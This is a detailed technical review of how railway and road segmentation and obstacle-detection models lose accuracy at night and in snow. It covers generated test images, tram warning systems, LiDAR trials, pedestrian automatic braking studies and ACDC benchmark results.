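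People and on-rail vehicles score only slightly lower in the snow images than in the redrawn sunny ones. People score 0.47 in snow and 0.48 in sunshine, and on-rail vehicles score 0.56 and 0.58, so nearly all of their apparent loss in snow comes from the redrawing. Scores fall more for the surfaces snow lies on, from 0.72 to 0.55 for trackbed and from 0.61 to 0.49 for terrain. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that snow makes kinds of ground harder to tell apart, but hardly any that it hides people or vehicles. Snow may still hide them, because the experiment did not test flakes on the lens or drifts that bury the lower half of an object.

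At night, the model still loses 41 points for on-rail vehicles and 16 for people relative to the sunny baseline. Some of this loss may be a real effect of darkness. But the comparison isolates that effect only if the generator draws trams as well at night as in sunshine, and at least one of the paper's examples suggests that it doesn't.

### Low scores without missed vehicles

Even if the night images were perfect, a low IoU for vehicles would not prove that the model missed them, because IoU also falls when the model labels other things as vehicles. This may have happened with the sky. Sky is the easiest class by day, but its IoU at night is only 0.14, which means the model labelled much of it as other classes. The paper's discussion of the night results doesn't mention this.

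Every sky pixel given another label counts as a false positive for that label, and a few such errors can sharply lower the score of a small class. Using the class shares that Zendel and colleagues published, sky covers about 21% of all RailSem19 pixels and on-rail vehicles about 0.5%. Suppose the model finds the same vehicle pixels at night as by day, and that its daytime misses and false positives are equal in number. If it then labels a little under a tenth of the sky as on-rail vehicle, the IoU for that class falls from 0.73 to 0.17, even though the model misses no more vehicles than by day. People cover only about 0.03% of the pixels, so mislabelling about one sky pixel in 600 as a person would lower their score from 0.62 to 0.32.

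Nothing in the paper indicates that the sky pixels went to these two classes, and vegetation or buildings seem likelier. But the calculation shows how little we can tell about missed objects from the class scores alone. A confusion matrix, which shows the classes that misclassified pixels were assigned to, would settle the question, and the researchers could produce one from the predictions they already had.

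The relevant measure is recall, TP / (TP + FN), the share of a class's pixels that the model finds. IoU has the same numerator and a denominator that is at least as large, so recall can't be lower than IoU. The model therefore found at least 17% of the on-rail vehicle pixels and at least 32% of the human pixels in the generated night images. The true shares could be anywhere between these minimums and, presumably, the daytime level.

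Siemens also led safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains that based its safety target on recall. The project set the acceptable probability of failure on demand at 1% and treated it as equivalent to 1 − recall. Under this target, the train's safety function has to work in 99 of 100 cases in which an obstacle requires it. The IoU for people, 0.62 by day and 0.32 at night, doesn't show whether a system meets the target, because the system has to detect the person in time and may need only part of the outline to do so.

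### Changing the conditions gradually

The generator can also produce steps between day and night. If z₀ is the original style vector and z₁ the night centre, then

z(t) = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁

gives a mixture that moves from the original style at t = 0 to full night at t = 1. This allows a tester to look for the point at which a model fails, which a comparison of two finished test sets can't show. Trains pass through dusk and enter tunnels, so a sudden failure somewhere between two conditions could be important even if the model works in both.

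Decker and colleagues present three such sequences, each with four images and the IoU of one object.

| Object and change | IoU in the four images |
|---|---|
| On-rail vehicle, towards night | 0.89, 0.90, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Rail track, from the original through a sunny version towards night | 0.95, 0.01, 0.06, 0.91 |
| Rail track, towards snow | 0.93, 0.93, 0.26, 0.10 |

The paper's clearest case of a missed object is the on-rail vehicle in front of the train, which the model stops detecting entirely between two neighbouring steps. Spilled sky pixels can't explain this, because an IoU of zero means that the model assigned the vehicle's class to none of its pixels. But the researchers say the vehicle looks increasingly unnatural as the image darkens, and they ask for a human auditor to inspect it more closely. A train operator would want to know whether a person could still recognise the vehicle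 in the third picture, because if not, the model's answer is arguably reasonable.

In the track sequences, the model confuses rail track with tram track even when a viewer sees almost no difference between the images. In the second sequence, the original photograph is already sunny and the generated sunny version looks much the same, but the model now classifies the rail track as tram track. Closer to night, it classifies the track correctly again. In the snow sequence, it also begins to make this mistake, although the track looks similar in all four images. The model must be reacting to something subtle in the surroundings or in the generated texture.

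The danger of confusing tram track with rail track depends on how the rest of the system uses the labels. In RailSem19, tram track means track on which road vehicles can also drive. A program that only needs to locate the rails could merge the two classes without losing anything, but one that expects cars on tram track and none on rail track might behave differently when the track is mislabelled.

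Such flips can't be very common. Over the whole test set, rail track scores 0.89 in both the original and sunny versions and 0.86 in snow, so large areas of track can't be changing class on balance. The researchers chose three striking sequences from 1,360 scenes and don't report how often the others behave this way. The intermediate steps are also mathematical mixtures, whereas at a real dusk the light fades, street lamps come on and the camera lengthens its exposure. A failure at t = 0.6 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular time of day or light level, so it is hard to translate into an ODD limit.

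### Separating model errors from image errors

Redrawing every test image with its own, unchanged style vectors would have been a fairly easy control. The generator's output would then approximate the original photograph, and any drop in IoU would come from the redrawing alone. This would isolate the effect of redrawing better than the comparison with sunny images, because the weather would stay the same.

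It would still not show whether the generator is worse at drawing night than day. To test that, the researchers could also redraw the real night photographs in RailSem19, using each photograph's own style. If PSPNet finds the vehicles in the real photographs but not in the copies, the generator is the cause. If it misses them in both, darkness is the more likely cause. The small number of images is a problem, since a random test set of 1,360 should contain only about 65 of the 405 known dark images, and perhaps ten of those show an on-rail vehicle. Training several models, each with a different part of the dataset held back, would let every dark image be tested once and raise the number of dark scenes with an on-rail vehicle to about 60.

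Decker and colleagues recommend human inspection, case by case, as the remedy. A stricter version would give annotators the generated night images without the labels and ask them to outline every person and vehicle. The test would then exclude any objects they couldn't find. With roughly 210 images of vehicles and 80 of people, this would probably take a few days.

Some evidence from real images agrees reasonably well with the results for rails. Raised rails lose eight points between the generated sunny and night versions, and the U-Net that Alexandrescu and Manole tested on real dark images lost four points for rails. The networks and classes differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the generated nights are not misleading for track. *Rail-DB*, which *Rail Detection* (2023) introduced, would allow a larger check because it contains 7,432 real images taken from trains in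 sunshine, in rain and at night, with the rails marked. No similar check exists for people or on-rail vehicles, the classes with the alarming scores.

### Later work with diffusion models and simulators

Decker and colleagues planned to add obstacles, people and vehicles to the rails and to try diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step and have since largely replaced GANs for image generation. The best test of this idea so far uses road scenes. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model to draw street scenes from Cityscapes label maps, then asked for night or snow in the text prompt. They scored 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated images and on real ones from the ACDC dataset.

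The mIoU on generated images correlated with the mIoU on real images at 0.85 for night and for snow. Scores on ordinary daytime images predicted real night and snow scores much less well, and for night the correlation was less than half as high. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. A GAN did nearly as well as the diffusion model, at 0.83 for night and 0.81 for snow, so using a GAN doesn't in itself discredit the Siemens test.

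But a high correlation only means that networks doing well on generated images tend to do well on real ones. If every network scored exactly 20 points lower on generated images than on real ones, the correlation would still be perfect. The method can therefore help a developer choose between models, while Decker and colleagues tested only one and wanted to know how much its performance dropped. They were also interested in individual classes, but these correlations are for the mIoU.

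The GAN's images were not especially realistic. Loiseau and colleagues measured how similar the generated and real images were using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of image features and is lower for more similar sets. The GAN's night images had an FID of 254 against the real night images, higher than the 237 for unaltered daytime images from Cityscapes. They note that differences in scene layout inflate all of these values. Still, the result suggests that generated images can be useful for ranking models even when they don't look convincingly like night.

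In *ContRail*, Alexandrescu, Petec and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on RailSem19 and used its images as additional training data. A U-Net trained only on 3,000 generated images reached an mIoU of 78.3% on real photographs, compared with 78.5% for one trained on the 3,000 originals. A network trained on both sets reached 80.2%, although it also went through twice as many training steps. The only classes were rail and background, so the results show that generated rails can be good enough for training, but not whether generated people or vehicles are. Early versions of the generator drew doubled and splintered rails, and a traffic light in one of the later examples still looked unrealistic, which the researchers attributed to the small number of samples. They did not use the generated images to test a model on night or snow scenes.

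*SynRailObs* (2025) covers the other half of the Siemens plan by generating obstacles in railway scenes. The generated objects at first clash visibly with the background, so a further step adjusts them to match. The paper states that detectors trained on these images can find real obstacles even in bad weather. This result is encouraging for training, but it concerns object detectors and doesn't show how much worse a given segmentation model performs as the light fades.

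Simulators offer another way to hold a scene fixed. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) records the movements of all vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replays them in fog, in rain and at night. Because CARLA calculates the light from a model of the scene, a pedestrian doesn't change shape when it gets dark, as may happen with a GAN. The simulated images look artificial, so the researchers use a diffusion model to make them more lifelike. This could bring back some of the same artifacts. They also use the diffusion model to add snow, which CARLA doesn't offer. *Scenario-Based Validation of Automated Train Systems Using a 3D Virtual Railway Environment* also uses a simulator, testing perception systems in a virtual rail scene under different conditions.

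## What follows when a train, tram or car misses an object

A segmentation error leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies on the faulty labels, nothing else detects the object in time, and too little distance remains to brake. Several rail systems use segmentation mainly to find the track and use a separate detector to find people and vehicles.

### From pixels to a warning in a tram

Valach and Gruber (2025) present RailSafeNet as a driver's aid for trams that needs only one ordinary camera. Two networks process each frame independently. SegFormer, a segmentation network, finds the rails and the track, and YOLOv8, an object detector, draws rectangles around people, cars and other objects. A rule-based program called the Distance Assessor then works out how close each object is to the track.

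A single image contains no distances, so the program uses the standard gauge of 1,435 mm between the rails as a ruler. At a given height in the image, it counts how many pixels wide the track is and calculates

p = track width in pixels / 1,435 mm

A border at a real distance D from the track then lies p · D pixels from the edge of the track mask. The program calculates this at several heights and joins the points to form three danger zones, reaching 60, 100 and 200 cm from the track. It checks twelve points along the edge of every rectangle. If any of them falls inside a zone, the program marks the object yellow, orange or red, depending on how close it is.

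If the detector, YOLOv8, misses a person, the Distance Assessor has no rectangle to check and gives no warning, however good the segmentation is. SegFormer can mislabel every pixel of a person without affecting the warning, provided that YOLOv8 finds the person and the track mask stays intact. Valach and Gruber added the detector because segmentation did badly on people and cars, merging some regions and leaving others incomplete or missing. The low night score for people that Decker and colleagues measured therefore wouldn't translate directly into missed warnings in a system like this one.

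The evidence for the detector is thin, however. Further training on RailSem19 raised its average precision from 72.3% to 81.4% for people and from 68.3% to 80.5% for cars, but that training relied on the dataset's few hand-labelled people, cars and trucks. If the team split these 80/10/10, as it did the images, the test set contained about 23 people and one truck. RailSem19 also has no hand-drawn labels for people beside the track, who are the main reason for the danger zones. Unless the team added such labels, the training treated these people as background.

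### When the track mask is wrong

Even a perfect rectangle around a person may not trigger a warning if the track mask is too narrow. Suppose the track is 100 pixels wide at some height in the image, and the 200 cm zone should extend 139 pixels beyond its edge. If SegFormer misses 10 pixels along the left edge, the program treats the remaining 90 pixels as the full gauge. It then makes the zone only 125 pixels wide and starts it 10 pixels too far in. The zone's left border moves 24 pixels, or about 34 cm, towards the track. The 60 cm zone loses about 20 cm, a third of its width. A mask that is too wide expands the zones and causes false warnings.

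If snow covers both rails and the network finds no track, there are no zones for a person to enter, so the program would presumably treat every detected person as safe. A safer design would report the missing track to the driver as a fault.

Valach and Gruber checked the zones at a depot in Pilsen by marking the three distances with tape around a stationary tram and taking photographs from the driver's position. On a curve, a mask that was slightly too narrow on the left moved the border inwards by 3 to 4 cm. On the right, the calculated zone was a little too wide, because a horizontal line crosses a curving track at an angle and makes it look broader. The errors were small, but the photographs show a short stretch of track, and the team had masked out all the other tracks. We can't tell from this check how accurate the zones are far ahead of a moving tram or with snow on the rails.

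### Simulated snow in the training images

The team tried three tiers of augmentation, which means altering training images at random so that a network learns to cope with more variation.

| Tier | Changes to the training images | Reported IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.58 and 0.56 for two sizes of SegFormer |
| 2 | Shifts, rotations, flips, colour and brightness changes, blur, blanked-out patches | None |
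| 3 | As tier 2, plus simulated rain, fog, snow and sun flare, and camera noise | 0.641 to 0.650 with 11 classes, 0.598 with 21 |

In the paper's list of settings, the levels run from 0 to 2, so "level 2" in the best runs is presumably the third tier. The gain of about seven points can't be credited to the simulated weather, because those runs also came from a long search over other training settings. The team had also dropped the classes with poor labels and cleaned up the predicted masks before scoring. On all 21 classes, SegFormer scored 0.563 before this clean-up, slightly below the 0.576 of the 2019 network from Zendel and colleagues. The clean-up and a scoring rule that ignores patches of up to 12 by 12 pixels raised its score to 0.598.

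All these scores come from RailSem19's usual mix of images. Valach and Gruber report no separate test on real night or snow images, so their results don't show whether training on simulated snow helps on real snow. A fairly easy way to find out would be to train the same network once with tier 2 and once with tier 3, then score both on hand-picked snowy images.

### Stopping distance and the size of a person

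A warning is useful only if it comes early enough. A vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a needs a distance of

v t + v² / (2a)

to stop. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and level track or road. The camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees, which corresponds to a focal length of 960 pixels. An object's height in the image is the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance.

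| Vehicle | Speed | Braking rate | Stopping distance | Height of a 1.7 m person at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 160 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | 1,280 m | 1 pixel |
| Tram | 50 km/h | 1.2 m/s² | 94 m | 17 pixels |
| Car | 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 28 m | 59 pixels |

The figures depend on the assumptions. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) gives braking distances of up to 1,000 metres for trains and about 70 metres for cars. The formula used here gives about 70 metres for a car at 90 km/h. A tram braking harder in an emergency, at 2.5 m/s², would stop in about 52 metres, but standing passengers might fall.

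The tram's pedestrian is about 5 by 17 pixels, which is roughly one cell high in a network whose internal grid has 16-pixel cells. The detectors in *SynRailObs* performed much worse on obstacles of about that size. Obstacles 70 metres away at the test site appeared smaller than 20 pixels, and the mean average precision of four detectors fell from 69–74% within 15 metres to 42–48% at 60 to 75 metres. *SynRailObs* attributes part of this decline to a shortage of distant obstacles in the data. The tram has to react from farther away than the longest distance in that test.

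Late recognition can be nearly as bad as none. If the tram recognises the person at 60 metres instead of 94, it brakes but still hits them at about 33 km/h. During a miss that lasts two seconds, the tram travels 28 metres.

A longer lens would make distant objects larger in the image but narrow the camera's view. To make a person 20 pixels high at 1,280 metres, the camera would need a focal length of about 15,000 pixels, and its view would be only 7 degrees wide. Fifty metres ahead of the train, it would cover a strip just over 6 metres across, so it would miss somebody walking towards the track. In a curve with a radius of 1,500 metres, the track would leave the picture after about 190 metres. A fast train would therefore need several cameras, or one that turns to follow the line, and vibration would blur the magnified image. A longer lens also wouldn't illuminate a person standing far beyond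 the reach of the headlights.

### Sensors that bring their own light

LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses, so it works in the dark. *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance* (Kageyama, 2024) reports a test of it at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. A truck carried a camera, nine LiDARs and two headlights, and people in different clothes stood on a straight test road at distances of up to 600 metres. At night, the camera alone had difficulty detecting a person at 300 metres, but the camera and LiDAR together succeeded. With all nine LiDARs, the system detected a person at up to 400 metres in more than 90% of cases.

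A range of 400 metres is enough to stop a train from about 88 km/h at the braking rate used above. Kageyama estimated that 14 LiDARs would extend the range to 500 metres. The truck stood still during the recordings, so the result still has to be confirmed on a moving train. Falling snow also reflects laser pulses and could reduce the range.

This design can report an object without recognising it. If the LiDAR finds a solid shape that the camera can't classify, the system labels it "unknown" and can still raise an alarm. But the LiDAR can't correct a wrong track mask. Like RailSafeNet, the system uses a segmentation network to find the rails in the camera image, derives the clearance area from the gauge and raises an alarm only for objects inside that area.

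LiDAR data also need segmentation to identify what the sensor has detected, and this too gets less accurate with distance. Münger, Ronecker and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes*, trained a network to label each laser point in OSDaR23. Its IoU for people was 80% within 20 metres, 31% between 60 and 80 metres and 45% between 80 and 100 metres. For track, IoU fell from 87% in the nearest band to 8% in the farthest.

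The researchers suspected a shortage of distant examples, since the training data contained about 5,900 labelled instances of people in the nearest distance band and 100 in the farthest. Copying people into more distant parts of other scenes raised the scores for people in the two far bands to 50% and 58%. For track, the researchers thinned out the nearby laser points to resemble distant ones, but the score in the farthest band reached only about 14%. A sensor that works in the dark can therefore still perform poorly at long range. Thermal and near-infrared cameras are other options that have been tested on night scenes.

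### What trains and trams hit

Kageyama also analysed 8,343 cases from 20 years of Japanese records in which trains struck obstacles or obstacles caused long delays. People accounted for 57%, cars and motorcycles for 42%, and falling rocks, trees and avalanches for 0.3%. Between five in the morning and midnight, when most lines run, the number of cases did not differ significantly between day and night.

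Klammsteiner, Döller and colleagues, in *Vision Based Stationary Railway Track Monitoring System*, cite 1,331 major railway accidents in the EU in 2020, 798 (60%) of which involved unauthorised people on the track. For trams, Valach and Gruber cite a study of 7,535 incidents in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden with 8,802 injuries. About 3% of these were fatal and almost a quarter were serious. Most of the crashes involved pedestrians or cyclists.

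Human and car are therefore the classes that matter most for collisions with obstacles. A standard RailSem19 test doesn't score motorcycles or bicycles. The Japanese breakdown has no separate category for on-rail vehicles, which the Siemens model no longer detected in the simulated night. Accident counts don't measure severity, though, and a rare collision with another train can kill many passengers.

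The Japanese data do not show that darkness makes little difference to a camera. Fewer trains run late in the evening and fewer people are about, so the risk per train may well be higher. Drivers also often see an obstacle too late even by day. If the example train began reacting at 240 metres, the median daytime distance from Tagiew and colleagues, it would hit the person at about 147 km/h. If it began at 60 metres, slightly more than their night-time median, it would hit the person at about 159 km/h. For a train this fast, seeing four times as far lowers the impact speed by only about 12 km/h. A detector with a much longer range could change this, and its performance at night would then matter a great deal.

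### What can contain a missed object

Railways mostly use signals rather than sight to keep trains far enough apart to stop. The signalling system divides the line into sections and detects trains with equipment on the track, such as axle counters that register each wheel. A train may enter a section only if it is clear, and automatic protection can brake a train that passes a stop signal. If a camera misses a train ahead on such a line, the signals should already have stopped the train behind. This safeguard is much weaker in depots, during some signal failures and on city streets, where trams commonly run on sight and missing a tram ahead can be an immediate danger.

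Signalling doesn't detect a person who climbs a fence or walks along an open line, because a person doesn't register on an axle counter. It also doesn't normally detect a fallen tree or a car that has left a road. Level crossings are a partial exception, because they have barriers and some have obstacle detectors that can keep the signals at red. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, covers fixed cameras at crossings as well as sensors on the train. A fixed camera can see an obstacle before the train is close, even when a bend blocks the view from the train.

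Klammsteiner and colleagues tried fixed cameras on a mountain railway in Austria. Their program combines an object detector with a comparison between the current picture and an earlier one of the empty track. The comparison can find stones or mud that the detector never learned to recognise, and a human then checks the alarm. They tested the comparison on 186 snowy images and 101 others, none taken at night. It missed some obstacles that had little contrast with the background. The test camera took only about one picture a minute, which may be enough to detect a landslide, but a person can walk onto the track between two pictures.

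On the vehicle, tracking objects over successive frames can bridge short gaps in detection. But misses tend to come in long runs, because a dark coat in front of dark ballast looks much the same in the next frame. If misses were independent, a network that misses a person in 30% of frames would miss them five times in a row only about once in 400 times, and at 25 frames per second a tram at 50 km/h moves less than three metres in five frames. Tracking also can't bridge a gap if the network never found the person to begin with.

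Driving more slowly helps against every kind of miss. With the braking rates above, a train that can recognise people only within 60 metres has to stay below about 32 km/h to stop in time, and a tram below about 39 km/h. Such a limit is practical for a tram on a few dark streets, but it would make a main-line train much less useful.

When a train's sensors miss an object, the remaining safeguard is a driver, if the train has one. Grades of automation (GoA) run from GoA0, fully manual driving, to GoA4, a train without staff. At GoA2, the train accelerates and brakes automatically while a driver watches the track. At GoA3, an attendant is on board but nobody has to watch the line ahead. Münger and colleagues name the Lausanne metro M2 as a working GoA4 system, and explain that open lines are harder to automate because they lack physical barriers and obstacles are unpredictable. If the driver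 stays attentive, a perception error at GoA2 can leave the railway roughly as safe as before. On an open line at GoA3 or GoA4, a person's life may depend on the sensors.

### Pedestrian braking on dark roads

The best evidence of how darkness contributes to actual crashes comes from cars. This evidence covers complete automatic emergency braking systems, which combine a camera, radar or both with software and brakes. None of the results isolates the effect of segmentation, and some of the cars may not use it.

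*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. According to detailed records of almost 650 of the crashes, the system lowered the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads.

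Street lighting thus seems to restore the whole benefit. Speed may explain part of the result, though, because unlit roads tend to be faster and the study also found no benefit at speed limits of 50 mph or more. Some newer systems do better. In the first IIHS night ratings, 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half received a basic score or no credit (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). When the motoring association AAA tested cars at 25 mph on a closed course, they avoided the pedestrian dummy at night in 60% of cases, compared with none in 2019 (Carrier Management, 2025).

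The average doesn't show how much cars differ. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 SUVs towards a dummy at 40 km/h in the dark, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Mazda hit it in 88% of trials, the Honda in 84% and the Subaru in 2%. At that speed a car needs about 20 metres to stop, and a person at 20 metres is over 80 pixels high in the example camera, so small size in the image can't explain the failures. The Subaru's result also shows that hardware already on sale can avoid nearly all such collisions, at least with a dummy and at low speed.

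Reflective strips on the joints and limbs help human drivers recognise a walking person, but the Mazda and the Honda did not slow down for a dummy wearing them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a human form. AAA also found that the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. This matters for road workers, who wear such clothing at night so that drivers will see them.

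Radar does not fully solve the problem either. IIHS tested eight small SUVs by day and in full darkness. The only one with radar but no camera performed the same in both, but it was the worst of the eight by day. The two best at night used both sensors, while three others with both did no better than the two that relied on cameras alone.

A manufacturer could catch more pedestrians by letting the car brake on weaker evidence, but the car would then brake more often when nothing is in its way. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press article, mentions truck drivers' complaints about braking triggered by guardrails and overpass shadows. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

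Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, a US rule issued in May 2024, would require new cars and light trucks to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds of up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issued the rule, now wants to move that date to 1 September 2031. The title of its press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading, because the agency has only proposed the delay and is inviting comments for 60 days. The agency says the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in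 low light.

Carmakers sued in early 2025 to block the rule, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology, and the case is still pending, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reprinted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Doubling that number would overstate the deaths caused by a two-year delay, because new cars replace old ones slowly and almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking.

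## Road models on real night and snow images from the ACDC dataset

Photographs of real dark and snowy streets avoid the artifacts that make the Siemens results hard to interpret. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) presents the largest collection of such photographs with reliable pixel labels, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. Five networks trained only on Cityscapes score 19–30% mIoU on its night images and 33–43% on its snow images. Training on ACDC's labels recovers most of the loss, but night scores remain roughly ten points below snow scores.

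### Collecting and labelling the images

ACDC contains 4,006 images, with 1,006 taken at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. Its labels use the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a network trained on one dataset can be tested on the other without changes. Previously, the largest sets with labels that the ACDC team considers reliable were Dark Zurich for night, with 201 images, and WildDash for snow, with 26.

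The team recorded several days of video from a car in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside. Each recording contains only one of the four conditions, so the dataset has no snowy nights. A snow image can show falling snow, lying snow or both, and the published scores group these cases together. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, then picked complex and varied scenes. The scores therefore probably understate how well a network would do on an average winter drive.

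For every recording, the team drove the same route again in clear daylight and matched the frames by GPS position. Annotators labelled the images in two stages, as for Dark Zurich. In the second stage, they could use the original video as well as the matching clear image. They had 20 minutes for this stage and prioritised road users and distant or unclear objects. The whole process took 3.3 hours per image on average, about twice as long as in Cityscapes.

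The video helps annotators most with people, because a pedestrian in shadow may appear under a street lamp a second later. Across all four conditions, annotators identified 84.9% of the pixels from the image alone and another 7.5% with the extra material. The last 7.5% stayed unlabelled and don't count in the tests.

Each condition has 400 images for training, about 100 for validation and 500 for testing. The team split the images by location so that no place appears in more than one set, and it keeps the test labels secret. An extended version of ACDC adds labels for 1,503 of the clear-weather images, which raises the total to 5,509.

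### Losses of networks trained on clear days

The table gives the mIoU, in percent, of five networks trained only on Cityscapes. A dash means the ACDC paper has no score on clear images for that network.

| Network | Clear (Cityscapes) | Night | Snow | Rain | Fog | All ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 65.1 | 30.1 | 40.2 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 38.0 |
| RefineNet | – | 29.0 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 46.4 | 43.7 |
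| DeepLabv3+ | – | 25.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 41.6 |
| DANet | – | 19.1 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 34.7 | 33.1 |
| HRNet | 80.4 | 20.6 | 35.1 | 44.8 | 38.4 | 35.3 |

All five models do worst at night. Compared with the clear-weather scores in Sakaridis and colleagues' supplement, DeepLabv2 loses 35 points at night and 25 in snow, while HRNet loses 60 at night and 45 in snow. HRNet beats DeepLabv2 by 15 points on clear images but trails it by almost 10 at night, so a developer who chose between them by Cityscapes score would pick the one that does worse in the dark.

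Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had adapted too closely to Cityscapes. To check, they trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It then scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding images of bad conditions to the training data did not lower its score in good conditions.

Newer networks lose much less. *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Bruggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2023) used a SegFormer trained only on Cityscapes as its source model. This SegFormer scored 59.4% over all of ACDC, 24 points more than HRNet. On clear Cityscapes images, a SegFormer in the comparison by Leta and colleagues reaches 81.0%, about the same as HRNet, although it may differ in size from the one tested on ACDC. Night is still hard for the SegFormer source model, which scored only 41.7% on the night images of Dark Zurich.

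The SegFormer result also overturns a conclusion of the 2021 paper. Sakaridis and colleagues argued that labels from bad conditions help more than a better network design, because DeepLabv2 trained on ACDC beat every network trained elsewhere. But its score of 55.3% is four points lower than SegFormer's score without training on any ACDC images.

Some of the loss at night comes from mislabeled sky, which has little to do with safety. All five networks have an IoU for sky between 0.1% and 6.6% at night. Sky accounts for about 5 of the 14 points between RefineNet's night and snow scores. The Siemens model also lost the sky in its generated night images. Since the same failure occurs here with real photographs, it was not necessarily an artifact of image generation.

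### People, vehicles and signs

The next table shows IoU by class for the same Cityscapes-trained networks. The ranges run from the worst to the best of the five.

| Class | Night: DeepLabv2 | Night: all five | Snow: DeepLabv2 | Snow: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 44.1 | 19.2–44.1 | 50.4 | 25.1–50.4 |
| Car | 64.1 | 29.1–64.1 | 73.7 | 56.5–82.7 |
| Truck | 11.9 | 0.9–11.9 | 27.6 | 13.4–39.5 |
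| Train | 42.4 | 9.0–42.4 | 60.9 | 53.7–61.1 |
| Traffic sign | 25.6 | 19.6–25.6 | 40.7 | 40.7–57.7 |
| Traffic light | 22.9 | 22.9–34.2 | 35.7 | 35.6–53.1 |
| Road | 77.0 | 50.0–77.0 | 68.5 | 47.6–73.9 |
| Sidewalk | 22.9 | 4.5–24.0 | 26.6 | 5.4–32.6 |
| Terrain | 16.1 | 3.4–21.6 | 3.6 | 0.0–4.1 |

Signs are much harder to segment at night than in snow. Each network scores at least 15 points lower on them at night, and four of the five score about 25 or more points lower. Scores for people differ by only 2 to 6 points, but they are low in both conditions, so the small difference is no reason to trust a Cityscapes-trained network with pedestrians in the dark.

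Snow degrades segmentation of the ground most. Terrain, the class for grass and soil, almost disappears from the predictions, which is unsurprising because nothing in Cityscapes trains a network to label a white surface as grass. Snow-covered trackbed and terrain also lost the most accuracy in Decker and colleagues' generated images, so the real photographs support that part of their result.

The train class, which in Swiss towns presumably consists mostly of trams, is the closest match to RailSem19's on-rail vehicles. All five networks score 13 to 47 points lower on it at night than in snow. Decker and colleagues found a 39-point difference between their generated night and snow images. The agreement is only rough, because trains are a rare class and a few large trams can move the score considerably.

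Class scores from a single network can be misleading even for common classes. Over all ACDC conditions, the 2021 DeepLabv2 has an IoU of 43.1% for people and 27.7% for signs. The DeepLabv2 source model of Bruggemann and colleagues, also trained on Cityscapes and tested on the same ACDC images, has 21.3% for people and 45.6% for signs. Their mIoU scores differ by only 1.5 points, yet the choice of network can determine whether people or signs appear to be the bigger problem.

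The 2021 model's IoU for signs is 10.7% in fog, less than half the night figure, so its low sign score isn't mainly a night effect either. Its IoU for people in fog is 17.6%.

### Separating darkness and snow from camera and place

ACDC images differ from Cityscapes images in camera and location as well as light and weather. The team recorded ACDC with a GoPro action camera in Switzerland, whereas most Cityscapes streets are German. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location doesn't contribute to the drop in performance because both datasets come from central Europe, and that ACDC therefore isolates the effect of visual conditions. This argument doesn't account for the different camera. Bruggemann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ACDC, describe the clear ACDC images as sharing geography and sensor characteristics with the bad-weather images, but only visual condition with Cityscapes.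 By that description, camera and location do contribute to the drop.

For one experiment in the ACDC paper, the team trained DeepLabv3+ on the 400 training images from one condition and tested it on the other conditions.

| Training images | mIoU at night | mIoU in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 40.7 | 59.1 |
| ACDC rain | 46.0 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 38.0 | 70.5 |
| ACDC night | 59.2 | 49.6 |

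Training on rainy daytime images, with no night images, raises the night score by 21 points. Training on night images raises it by 34 points. So daytime images taken with the same camera and in the same country as the night images can provide more than 60% of the improvement. For snow, training on rain images provides about 75% of the improvement that training on snow images does.

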